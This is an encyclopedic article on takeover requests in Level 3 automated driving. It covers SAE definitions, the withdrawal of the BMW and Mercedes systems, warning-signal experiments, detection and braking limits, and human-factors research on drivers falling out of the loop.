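# Takeover requests and the handback of control in conditionally automated driving

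## What Level 3 driving is and where it stands

In conditional driving automation, or Level 3 automation, a car does all of the driving under set conditions and relies on a person to take over when it reaches its limits. Until then, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road and read, type or watch a film. The car ends this period with a signal called a takeover request. The handback that follows is a change of control from machine to human that the machine initiates.

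The handback is difficult because someone who has been neither steering nor watching has to start doing both, at speed, within seconds. Researchers first ran experiments on this problem in the late 1990s, for automated motorway lanes that had been proposed but not built. They began a second, larger round in about 2010, as carmakers started to sell systems that could steer and brake. A similar problem arises with weapon systems that abruptly return a decision to their operators.

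### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The current edition of its standard is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). For handbacks, the important differences are between Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the system without waiting for a warning. Some Level 2 cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers still may not look away from the road for long, and a camera often monitors their eyes.

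At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task, including watching and reacting to traffic, as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic conditions it is designed for. The person becomes a fallback-ready user, who does not have to watch the road but must be able to respond to a takeover request.

A Level 4 car also has a limited domain, but it can always bring itself to a safe stop, so the person in the driver's seat is free to ignore any prompt to drive.

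A Level 3 user therefore has to do less than watch the drive but more than a passenger would. SAE International calls this receptivity and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without monitoring the alarm. The duty extends slightly beyond takeover requests. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the fallback-ready user should feel it and step in, even if the system has not issued a request. The user is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

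Some Level 3 cars can stop themselves safely in favourable places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder. They remain Level 3 because a Level 4 car must be able to do this in every case within its domain. SAE's levels describe the roles designers assign, regardless of what people do. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is therefore still the driver, and a Level 3 car remains Level 3 if its user falls asleep.

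### One handover on a motorway

Suppose a Level 3 car is moving at 60 km/h in a morning queue while the driver answers e-mail. E-mail is a non-driving task, a term that covers anything the driver does instead of driving. After a few minutes, the driver is out of the loop, which means they have lost physical control of the vehicle and current knowledge of the driving situation. They have also lost situation awareness, meaning that they are no longer perceiving what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The driver may remember a lorry ahead but not know about a motorcycle that has since come up on the left.

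The system issues a takeover request when it detects a limit. The queue may be dissolving, so that traffic will soon move faster than the system's operating domain allows. The approved stretch of road may be ending, or a radar sensor may have failed. The system can handle some disturbances without the driver. In one of SAE's examples, the lane markings fade for a short stretch, and the system continues by using its map and following the car in front. When the markings fade again and stay faded, it issues a takeover request. Some limits, such as a motorway exit, are on the map many kilometres ahead, but the system can't warn of a crash scene round a bend until its sensors detect it.

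The system issues a takeover request, usually with lights and sound. (SAE calls this a "request to intervene", and United Nations vehicle rules call it a "transition demand".) The time budget runs from the request until the system reaches its limit or the car reaches the hazard. By SAE's definition, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and it may slow the car during that time. With an illustrative budget of ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A carmaker that wants to raise the speed limit of its Level 3 system from 60 to 130 km/h and still give the same warning time for an unmapped hazard therefore needs sensors with more than twice the range.

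During the first part of the budget the driver looks up, puts the phone or keyboard away, and brings hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. None of this yet changes the car's path. The first deliberate steering, braking or switching input does, or at least shows an intention to, and the time from the request to that input is the takeover time. What remains is the takeover buffer:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

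If the driver's first input comes four seconds into the ten, the buffer is six seconds. A negative buffer means the car reached its limit before the driver did anything. During a positive buffer, the driver may still be working out what is happening, and any braking or lane change has to fit into it too.

If all goes well, the sequence ends in stable manual driving. Takeover quality describes how safely and steadily the person drives after resuming control. A driver can have a short takeover time but poor takeover quality, for example by jerking the wheel after a second and a half and swerving into an occupied lane.

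If nobody responds to the takeover request, the car automatically performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. SAE's taxonomy does not guarantee that a Level 3 car will find a safe place to stop, and one of the standard's illustrations shows the car stopping in its lane. United Nations and Chinese technical rules set their own requirements.

### Who starts the change of control

A takeover request is one of several ways to pass control between a person and a car, and experiments on one kind do not automatically apply to another. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies these changes by who initiates them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they have to happen. It uses only six of the eight possible combinations because it treats every change that the automation starts as mandatory, since software follows rules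 and has no preferences to act on.

| Who starts it | Who drives afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | The driver switches off adaptive cruise control on a quiet road |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | The driver spots a failure that the system has not flagged |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | The driver switches on adaptive cruise control |
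| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | The driver feels ill and can no longer drive |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | The system reaches its limit and issues a takeover request |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | The car brakes by itself because the driver has not reacted |

A handback is risky because, as the table shows, the automation starts the change but the driver has to cope with it. When the same party starts the change and ends up in control, as when a driver chooses to take over or the car brakes automatically in an emergency, that party is usually prepared. Lu and colleagues use the term "passive" for changes that one party starts and the other has to cope with. The party in control beforehand is responsible for preparation, so in a handback the automation has to confirm that the driver is able to drive and get the driver ready. The reverse problem arises when the driver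 gives control to the automation, because the driver might engage it in snow that it cannot handle.

The burst tyre belongs in the second row, where the driver acts because something is plainly wrong, with no request and no time budget. Not every handback comes with a request at a system limit. Some traffic-jam assistants that Lu and colleagues describe simply disengaged when the driver's hands had been off the wheel for between 10 and 30 seconds. Researchers have also proposed systems that occasionally return control to keep the driver alert.

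Lu and colleagues also classify what the driver is doing at a given moment, which the SAE levels leave out. Their monitoring level, alpha, runs from 0 (no information from the road, as when asleep) to 1 (full awareness of what is going on). When the automation is steering and controlling speed, a driver who watches constantly is in State 3, one who glances up from time to time is in State 4, and one who does not watch is in State 5. All three states can occur in the same Level 3 car on the same trip. Manual driving is State 1, which is safe only when alpha is 1.

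In State 3, a takeover request requires the driver to change only who controls the car. In State 4 or 5, both control and monitoring have to change, and monitoring ought to change first. A driver can grab the wheel in a moment, but doing so does not immediately raise alpha to 1.

Lu and colleagues classified only successful changes of control, which is reasonable because it is hard to define formally what a failed one was meant to be. But this leaves a safety gap, because their classification tree has no branch for a driver who never responds to a takeover request, and every Level 3 car needs a plan for that case.

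### The cars

Honda offered the first Level 3 car in March 2021, when it began leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan. The system drove the car in congested expressway traffic at up to about 50 km/h.

Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany with Drive Pilot, an option for the S-Class and the electric EQS. Published accounts date it to 2021 or 2022, probably because German approval came in December 2021 and sales began the following spring. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, it worked on motorways, and the German vehicle authority approved an increase in its maximum speed to 95 km/h at the end of 2024. *Autonomous Driving* gives no exact price, only "a high surcharge".

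BMW's system, Personal Pilot L3, reached the 7 Series in March 2024. According to the launch announcement, BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, it was available only in Germany, cost €6,000 including tax, and worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. BMW presented it as the first system of its kind to work in the dark. Drivers could edit e-mails or stream video on the central display, but had to be ready to resume driving whenever the situation required it or the suitable stretch of road ended. The system issued the takeover request through visual and acoustic signals, and if the driver did not respond, it brought the car to a controlled standstill.

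The system's operating domain was narrower than its speed limit suggests. BMWBlog lists roadworks, toll plazas, rain and temperatures below 3°C among the conditions in which it would not operate, and the temperature limit rules out many German winter mornings. (BMWBlog also gives the option price as €5,110, lower than BMW's launch figure.) In any of these conditions, the system either will not start or has to hand control back to the driver. A traffic-jam system also hands back control whenever the jam clears, so the owner pays for free time that comes in periods of unpredictable length.

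Both German makers gave up on Level 3 driving in early 2026. In February, heise reported that Mercedes had left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class for lack of interest. BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series, due that April, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, told journalists that "the demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable", and that BMW would return to higher levels once it had a workable business model. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that the system needed expensive lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and did not work at normal cruising speed even on the motorways where drivers could use it.

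Buyers were comparing Personal Pilot L3 with the kind of Level 2 motorway assistant that replaced it. BMW sells this assistant in its iX3 for €1,450, about a quarter of Personal Pilot L3's launch price, and expected to charge a similar amount in the 7 Series. It works at up to 130 km/h with hands off the wheel and can change lanes when the driver looks into the side mirror. According to electrive, its certification allows BMW to offer it in 60 countries. Unlike Personal Pilot L3, it doesn't allow the driver to look away from the road, and the driver remains responsible throughout. Mercedes also moved from Level 3 to Level 2 with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers from door to door under the driver's supervision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that the system's early-access programme in the United States was due to begin in selected Californian cities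 in December 2026.

Neither company blames the handover in these accounts. The withdrawal is evidence about price and usefulness, not about whether drivers can take over safely. The two are connected, though, because limiting the system to low speeds and fair weather makes a handback easier to manage but the product harder to sell. Some industry executives think that passing control back and forth creates difficult questions of safety and liability, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026).

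heise had counted Mercedes and BMW as the only makers offering Level 3 in Germany, so their departure emptied that market, at least for new models. It had not refilled by November, when Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* described both companies as having left Level 3 for the time being.

### China and the United States

Level 3 activity has moved to China. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 cars, one from Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Fleet companies connected with the makers, not private owners, ran the cars, which could use the system only on designated roads.

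In October 2026, Volkswagen announced a permit to test Level 3 cars on public roads in Hefei, where it has its largest research centre outside Germany. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, notes that Volkswagen cannot sell such cars to customers under this permit and did not disclose how many vehicles the permit covers or which roads they may use. Volkswagen plans to offer Level 3 to customers in China in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*.

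General Motors has the main announced project in the United States. It has promised "eyes-off" motorway driving for 2028, first on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV. In October 2026 it extended the plan to large petrol SUVs, light pickups and crossovers, without giving dates. The test vehicles have duplicate steering, braking and 12-volt power, and turquoise lights on the dashboard and mirrors will show when the system is driving. In *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026), Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, says a whole group of companies is aiming at 2028 for systems that work at highway speed and on more kinds of road than today's systems do.

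It is disputed whether GM's system is Level 3, and GM says it is not. In *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, Walford (2026) quotes GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, as saying, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." Anderson distinguishes systems that need a human ready to take over from systems that do not, and GM intends to go straight to the second kind. Its stated aim is a car that operates safely without continuous supervision.

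That phrase could describe Level 3 or Level 4, because neither requires continuous supervision. SAE's scheme distinguishes them by what happens when the driver does not respond to a takeover request. If GM's car can always bring itself to a safe stop, it is Level 4 and Anderson is right, but if it depends on the driver in some situations, it is Level 3. Reports from 2025, when GM first announced the system, described people still taking over for motorway exits and complicated city streets, which is compatible with either level. A Level 4 motorway system also hands back control at the end of the motorway, to someone who may have been watching a film for an hour. The only difference is that the car brings itself to a safe stop if the driver is slow to respond.

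## How the car decides to ask and how it asks

How much warning a takeover request can give depends on what the car has to detect, how far away it can detect it, and how fast the car is travelling.

### What triggers a request

Planned events are limits already known from the map and route, such as an exit, a toll plaza or the end of the approved stretch. Detecting them requires an accurate position and an up-to-date map, but little input from the car's sensors. Designers can have the car warn the driver a minute ahead, even at 130 km/h. If a diversion closes the usual exit, the planned event becomes an unplanned one.

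The car has to detect unplanned events from its sensor data. For roadworks, it has to recognise cones, signs or parked machinery, or notice that the lane no longer matches the map. For missing lane markings, it has to measure how far ahead it can still trace the lane and how long the gap lasts. For bad weather, it can use wiper activity, the outside temperature and the distance at which its cameras and lidar still return usable data. Bad weather can itself be a reason for a request, and it also shortens the range at which the car can detect other reasons.

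The car's self-tests detect system failures, such as a radar that stops sending data, two sensors that disagree about the position of the car in front, or a drop in voltage. The warning time then depends on how long the remaining equipment can keep driving, not on detection range, which is why GM's test vehicles carry duplicate steering, braking and power. A car that loses a sensor on a straight also has more time than one that loses it halfway round a bend. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) describes a simulator experiment with eight events, in which drivers got four or seven seconds' warning. Two of the events were sensor errors on curves, and a third was a curve without lane markings. The others included roadworks, cyclists and a swerving vehicle.

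The fourth trigger is the driver's position or state. A seat or belt sensor can detect that the driver has climbed into the back, and a camera can detect closed eyes. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road, so the system has to distinguish someone reading a phone in their lap from someone dozing over it, and a lowered head is not enough to tell. If there is no hazard ahead, the request serves as a check on the driver, and a prompt response is enough to resolve it.

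### What detection range allows

For a limit at a fixed place on the road, the longest warning the car can give is the detection distance divided by its speed. A limit that the car detects 250 m ahead is 15 seconds away at 60 km/h and 7 seconds away at 130 km/h.

If the limit is an obstacle blocking the lane, the car also needs room to stop by itself in case the driver does not respond. The table is based on firm braking at 4 m/s², about half the braking a car can achieve in an emergency on a dry road.

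| Speed | Time to a limit 250 m ahead | Distance needed to stop | Longest wait before the car has to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 15.0 s | 35 m | 12.9 s |
| 95 km/h | 9.5 s | 87 m | 6.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 6.9 s | 163 m | 2.4 s |

Higher speed leaves less time for a handover because the car reaches the obstacle sooner and needs more distance to stop. At 130 km/h, the car can wait less than two and a half seconds for the driver. The car can brake during the handover to give the driver more time, but the driver then takes over a car that is already slowing hard with traffic behind it.

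These are best cases, because the system has to confirm what it has detected before it issues a request. If it issued one at the first odd reading, it would do so constantly. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 m if the system takes one second to confirm that a shape is a row of cones, leaving six seconds instead of seven. Bends, crests and lorries also hide things from a sensor, whatever its nominal range.

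### Lights, sounds and vibration

A driver watching a film may not see a lamp on the dashboard. Sound and vibration reach drivers wherever they are looking, but a beep might be a poor signal for someone on the phone. Petermeijer, Doubek and de Winter (2017), in *Driver response times to auditory, visual, and tactile take-over requests*, tested whether a signal works less well when the driver's task occupies the same sense. They divided 101 people in a driving simulator into three groups. One read newspaper articles, one watched a television comedy, and one played a guessing game over a hands-free call. Each driver received six requests, two by flashing lights, two by beeps and two by vibration in the seat, all more than ten seconds before an event such as roadworks or a closed lane.

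Drivers first moved the steering wheel after 2.29 seconds on average with lights, 1.54 seconds with beeps and 1.47 seconds with vibration. The expected clash between signal and task did not appear, and beeps worked about as well during a phone call as during reading. Drivers began to steer deliberately, by more than two degrees, after 5.3 to 5.9 seconds, with no significant difference between the signals. With that much time available, beeps and vibration got drivers started sooner than lights did but did not clearly lead to an earlier manoeuvre.

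Two details of the set-up limit how far the result applies. The experimenters placed the lights near whatever the driver was likely to be looking at, so an ordinary dashboard lamp might do worse. They also paused the comedy when a request came, so its soundtrack did not compete with later signals. A car can similarly blank its built-in screens, which stops the film and makes the request hard to overlook, but it cannot interrupt a paperback or a phone that is not connected to it.

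Combining signals helps slightly. Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over again*, had 24 people search for the largest circle on a screen while a simulated car drove at 120 km/h. The request came 223 m, or about seven seconds, before a stationary car in the lane. Drivers first touched the wheel after 1.83 seconds with beeps, 1.92 seconds with seat vibration and 1.67 seconds with both. Only the difference between vibration alone and the combination was statistically significant.

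Saving 0.2 seconds can lower the speed at impact by about 6 km/h under emergency braking, as Petermeijer and colleagues point out. In their experiment, though, drivers who braked did so after about 1.9 seconds regardless of the signal, and everyone avoided the stationary car. Redundancy is probably a better reason to combine signals, since loud music can mask a beep and a driver who has shifted position may not feel every motor in the seat. Comfort also matters, and drivers found the beeps alone more annoying than the vibration, but they rated the combination the most useful.

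### Escalation

When a takeover is planned, the car has time to start with a gentle request and make it harder to ignore in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers approached a motorway exit. Some requests had a single stage, and others moved from information to a warning to a command, using speech, moving graphics or both. With staged requests, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over faster, and reported more trust and less mental workload. The benefit was greatest for women and for drivers who did nothing until the command. Those who waited may have been preparing mentally during the earlier stages.

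*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a more forceful sequence. It was meant for people who had been allowed to sleep in a simulated car. Level 3 does not permit sleep, but the principle is the same. The reclined seat moved upright, a red steering wheel and a written instruction appeared on the display, a tone sounded, and a voice announced that the automation would end in 30 seconds. The tone repeated every five seconds and became continuous after 25 seconds. At 30 seconds an alarm sounded and the car came to a stop.

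A sequence like this suits a known exit or a slowly clearing traffic jam, but not roadworks detected 250 m ahead at 130 km/h, because the car would reach the cones before the second repeat of the tone. When the car detects a limit late, the request has to be at full strength from the start.

### Requests that say where to go, what to do or why

A vibration on one side of the seat could show the driver which way to steer. According to the survey *Vibrotactile displays*, the location and timing of vibrations convey information better than their strength or frequency. But in the experiment with 24 drivers, most did not notice that some of the beeps and vibrations came from the left or the right. Nearly all the drivers overtook on the left whichever side the signal came from, as German motorway rules require.

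Telling drivers to follow the direction of a seat vibration improves their accuracy, but not enough. Petermeijer, Cieler and de Winter (2017), in *Comparing spatially static and dynamic vibrotactile take-over requests in the driver seat*, told 18 people to change lanes to the side the seat indicated. Some patterns vibrated on one side, and others moved across the seat towards it. With the simulator switched off, people identified the side correctly 94% of the time for fixed patterns and 89% for moving ones. When they had to change lanes after a demanding memory task, the figures were 81% and 74%. The sample was too small for these differences to be statistically significant, but even the best rate would be too low if one of the lanes were occupied. People also responded about 0.2 seconds more slowly to the moving patterns. One likely reason is that a pattern moving left starts on the right,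 so for its first fifth of a second it feels much like a signal to go right.

Speech and symbols can carry a clearer message. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) compared cues that named the coming action, a lane change or a speed change, with cues that only announced that some action would be needed. The 45 participants watched driving videos and pressed buttons. The specific cue saved them 50 milliseconds when the action followed directly, and 37 milliseconds when a word puzzle, standing in for an incoming phone call, interrupted them first.

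These savings are tiny compared with takeover times, which are measured in seconds, and pressing a button is much simpler than checking a mirror and changing lanes. The cue also named an action without giving a reason. A reason, such as "roadworks ahead", might also help by telling the driver what to look for. Berger and colleagues cite earlier work in which more information about the hazard improved drivers' situation awareness, as measured by their eye movements. Researchers are now testing such messages together with other features of the signal. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) reports a simulator experiment with eight kinds of request, from a plain sound to an urgent combination of sound and image that also described the risk.

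### Fitting the request to the driver's task

If a driver's attention varies with what they are doing, the car could vary its takeover request too. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (*Your Interface, Your Control*, 2025) looked for rules it could follow to do this. In one of their two simulator experiments, 29 drivers used a tablet either to type city names or to search for a letter L among Ts. Seven seconds before a collision, a warning icon appeared on the windscreen or on a screen beside the steering wheel.

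Drivers missed 3 of the requests on the windscreen and 15 of those on the lower screen. When they responded, their average times were similar, at 2.59 seconds for the windscreen and 2.78 seconds for the lower screen. The main benefit of the windscreen was therefore that drivers missed fewer requests, which average response times alone would not show.

The task made less difference than the idea of adaptation suggests. Drivers took 2.84 seconds when typing and 2.53 seconds when searching, a statistically insignificant gap, and the windscreen did not help typists more than searchers. Gaze was more informative. Gomaa and colleagues sorted the drivers into two groups by their eye movements. The 14 who rested their eyes on the road for longer missed 4 requests, while the other 15 missed 14, 12 of them on the lower screen. A car that tracked the driver's gaze could use this difference without identifying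 the task.

Gomaa and colleagues compared fixed designs and then proposed rules for adapting the request, so no participant drove with an adaptive one. Their rule to use the lower screen for hazardous events in simple surroundings also fits the data badly. Every event in their display experiment was hazardous, and in the simpler surroundings drivers responded about three quarters of a second faster to the windscreen warning than to the lower screen, when each missed request is counted as seven seconds.

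### When no request comes

The car can request a takeover only if the system detects that it has reached its limit. If the software classifies an overturned lorry as empty road, it issues no request and the car continues at full speed, so even the best signal design doesn't help.

*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two crashes of this kind in China in 2022. Both involved Level 2 cars, whose drivers should have been watching the road. In one, the car steered itself onto a motorway exit ramp at 111 km/h without slowing. The steering assistance switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before impact, and the driver reacted only in the last 0.75 seconds. The exit was on the planned route, so a map alone does not guarantee a request. In the other crash, the car was heading for roadworks with cones, signs and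 a lit-up works vehicle. Ten seconds before impact, it was 250 m away and travelling at about 90 km/h. It gave no warning, although there was enough time for a useful one.

The researchers then tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers near these same limits on a track, with experienced drivers. They used eight arrangements of obstacles, mostly at 60 km/h. Neither car detected an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. One also missed a stationary car, a pedestrian standing in the road and, at 100 km/h, a broken-down car with a person behind it. The cars detected nothing and gave no warning in 9 of the 16 combinations of car and obstacle, and the test drivers intervened an average of 1.4 seconds before impact. Neither car had lidar, which the Level 3 BMW used, so the miss rate does not apply to Level 3.

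But it is more dangerous when the system misses something at Level 3, because the driver may be writing an e-mail instead of watching the road. A Level 3 car therefore needs some other protection. For example, it could have a second type of sensor and request a takeover if the two sensors disagree.

### When the request comes too late

In the track tests, Li and colleagues also drove both cars into curves of 250 m and 500 m radius at between 60 and 120 km/h, leaving the steering to the assistance system. In four of the twelve combinations of car, curve and speed, the car drifted out of its lane after a lane-departure warning.

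| Car | Curve radius | Speed | Distance from the lane line at the warning | Time from the warning to leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 m | 90 km/h | 0.21 m | 0.79 s |
| A | 250 m | 120 km/h | 0.19 m | 0.42 s |
| B | 250 m | 120 km/h | 0.36 m | 0.47 s |
| A | 500 m | 120 km/h | 0.18 m | 0.48 s |

Drivers in the simulator took about 1.5 seconds to start steering after a beep or a vibration. With a warning of half a second, the takeover buffer is therefore about minus one second. This comparison is harsh because a Level 2 driver should already be watching the bend, and the warnings were for lane departure. Neither car issued a takeover request during the tests.

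The lane-keeping function turned off as soon as the warning sounded, which is more troubling than the half second. A Level 3 system has to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and a carmaker cannot achieve that by adding a louder alarm to a Level 2 design.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds for steering and 4.12 seconds for braking, but they calculated these figures rather than measuring them. They started with the 1.4 seconds at which their test drivers had intervened. For steering, they added the shorter of the two cars' average lane-departure warning times, and for braking, they added an average response time from earlier literature. The half-second lane-departure warnings are a more solid finding than either minimum.

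### False and needless requests

Making the system more sensitive can reduce missed and late requests, but it also produces more unnecessary ones. A better measure of danger can ease this trade-off. A common measure is time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. It becomes infinite when both vehicles travel at the same speed, even if they are almost touching. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (Zu, Cai and Li, 2026) combines the braking that a situation would demand with the gap measured in seconds of travel. In computer simulations of Level 3 cars changing lanes, this raised the warning time from 0.86 to 1.84 seconds. Over 1,000 randomised runs, the false-alarm rate was 1.2%.

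If that rate held on the road, a car that changed lanes 20 times an hour would give a false warning about once every four hours. Even the longer warning would leave the driver only about a third of a second after the first steering movement. The simulations included no human drivers, so they cannot show how people would respond to either.

A needless takeover request is undesirable even if the driver responds perfectly, because it transfers control from a system that was handling the situation to a person who has just looked up from a film. After several needless requests, a driver may also respond more slowly to the next one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some drivers might switch the system off or start checking the road between requests. Checking the road would be safer but would defeat the purpose of Level 3.

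The experiments described here did not measure this effect, and in most of them a real obstacle, closed lane or exit followed each request. The closest evidence comes from the second experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, in which the car would stop driving itself after 4, 8 or 12 seconds but no hazard was in sight. Some of the 37 drivers let the whole time run out before taking over. By contrast, drivers in the beep-and-vibration experiment, who received consistently valid requests, became quicker and braked less often over 18 requests. Drivers would probably respond more slowly than in simulators like that one if their car often made needless requests.

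## What happens to drivers' attention while the car drives

Psychologists studied how people resume control from machines in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft well before cars could steer themselves.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described industrial plants in which computers ran the process and people stepped in when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. This made the operators' job harder, because they were left with mostly rare emergencies and no longer got any practice from the easy parts.

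Drivers can lose manual skill when the car drives for them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who has only been watching may start to overshoot and keep correcting, as a beginner does. This is more of a concern for someone whose car does most of the driving for months than for someone on a single trip.

Drivers lose their knowledge of the current situation much faster. People who run a process by hand keep in mind what it is doing and what it will probably do next, and they need time to build up that picture. According to Bainbridge, some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over. Drivers need less time than that, because a motorway is simpler than a refinery and much of what they need to know is visible through the windscreen. But a driver who has to act within seconds has very little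 information to go on.

Bainbridge advised that when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the machine must respond reliably by itself, and that nobody should build the process if the machine can't do this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A car that detects roadworks seven seconds ahead is close to this situation.

Level 3 avoids one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation. Bainbridge argued that people cannot watch for rare faults for long and that an alarm should monitor for them, and a takeover request is such an alarm. But someone still has to notice when the alarm itself fails, which a driver watching a film will not do.

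Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the failure until the autopilot could no longer do so. The jet then fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Similarly, a car that corrects its steering for a tyre losing pressure could keep the driver from noticing the problem until the car can no longer compensate.

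Endsley and Kiris tested the general idea in 1995, calling it "the out-of-the-loop performance problem". They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness accompanied slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, since people who follow a machine's decisions take in less than people who make their own. An intermediate level of automation, which left people some of the work, made up for the awareness they lost under full automation, according to *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of flight deck research.

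That remedy cannot be used at Level 3, where the automation by definition performs the entire driving task. The same review cites a meta-analysis of 18 automation experiments in which more automation reduced people's situation awareness and manual skill but improved their performance and lowered their workload, so these findings do not mean that automation makes things worse overall.

### In, on and out of the loop

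For years, some researchers used "out of the loop" to mean that the driver's hands were off the wheel, and others used it to mean that the driver wasn't paying attention. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) proposed definitions on behalf of a working group of academics, government researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan. Their definitions separate physical control from monitoring.

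| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring the situation |
|---|---|---|
| **In physical control** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Not in physical control** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A Level 2 driver who is supervising the automation properly is on the loop, while a Level 3 driver who is reading is out of the loop, as the designers intended. Less obviously, a driver who has physical control but is not monitoring is also out of the loop. This includes a driver daydreaming in an ordinary car and one who has just grabbed the wheel after a takeover request and does not yet know where the other cars are. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a continuum. By "monitoring" they mean understanding how the situation will develop, so looking at the road is not enough.

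Giving up physical control can impair drivers even if they never look away from the road. When people steer, they look where the car should go and their hands follow. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how this link between eyes and hands breaks down once the car steers itself. It cites an experiment in which drivers who had used automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers but were less stable after taking over.

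*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* found that drivers looked further ahead when the car was steering, and followed each point on the road for a shorter time. The researchers suggest that drivers were less certain of the car's path and looked further ahead to compensate. One possible reason is that turning the wheel yourself helps you predict where the car will go.

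Drivers can also lose situation awareness, which they need to plan manoeuvres. Driving involves keeping the car in its lane from moment to moment, planning manoeuvres over seconds or minutes, and choosing a route over minutes or hours. The car can show the route on a screen, but after a takeover request the driver has to resume both steering and planning at once.

### Looking away

In simulator studies cited by Merat and colleagues, higher levels of automation led drivers to look less at the road and more at other tasks.

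*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined how drivers occupied with another task respond to a takeover request. In a simulator, 57 people watched a blue box jump around a screen while the car drove on a motorway. They pressed a button when the box reached a given position or, in other versions of the task, when it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and a text message told them to take over and steer round a crash seven seconds ahead. Each person did this nine times, in light to heavy traffic, which left 466 usable takeovers.

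Drivers who had glanced at the road more often while the car drove looked back at it sooner after the takeover request. Glance frequency predicted how quickly they looked up far better than any other factor, including age and driving experience. How alert drivers said they had been beforehand mattered most for how fast they pressed the button that switched the car to manual.

An occasional glance at the road therefore seems to help, although people who glance up often may simply be more careful drivers. Drivers who looked at the road for longer also missed fewer takeover requests in Gomaa and colleagues' experiment on where to display warnings.

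### Mental load

Deciding to brake or change lanes takes more thought than pressing a button or looking up, which are close to reflexes. For these decisions, Liang and colleagues found that another factor mattered more, which they call spare capacity. It is the difference between what a driver is capable of and what the situation demands, and drivers rated both after each takeover.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict takeover time. When it used only drivers' age, experience and driving style, its typical error was 1.31 seconds. Adding the measures of situation awareness reduced the error to 1.23 seconds, and adding spare capacity instead reduced it to 1.15 seconds. Once the model included spare capacity, adding situation awareness made no significant further difference. Drivers with little spare capacity took longer to make their first deliberate input.

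This fits the idea that a driver can look up immediately but be slow to act because they are still thinking about the other task. But drivers gave the ratings after the event, and someone who has just steered hurriedly around a crash may call it demanding for that reason. The box task also occupied both eyes and memory, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of looking away from those of thinking about something else. An error of more than a second is large for a seven-second time budget, so a car could not rely on such a model to predict how long a particular driver will need.

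### Boredom and fatigue

The classic evidence on boredom comes from vigilance studies, in which people watch for rare signals. Bainbridge, citing work published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People also dislike such work. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

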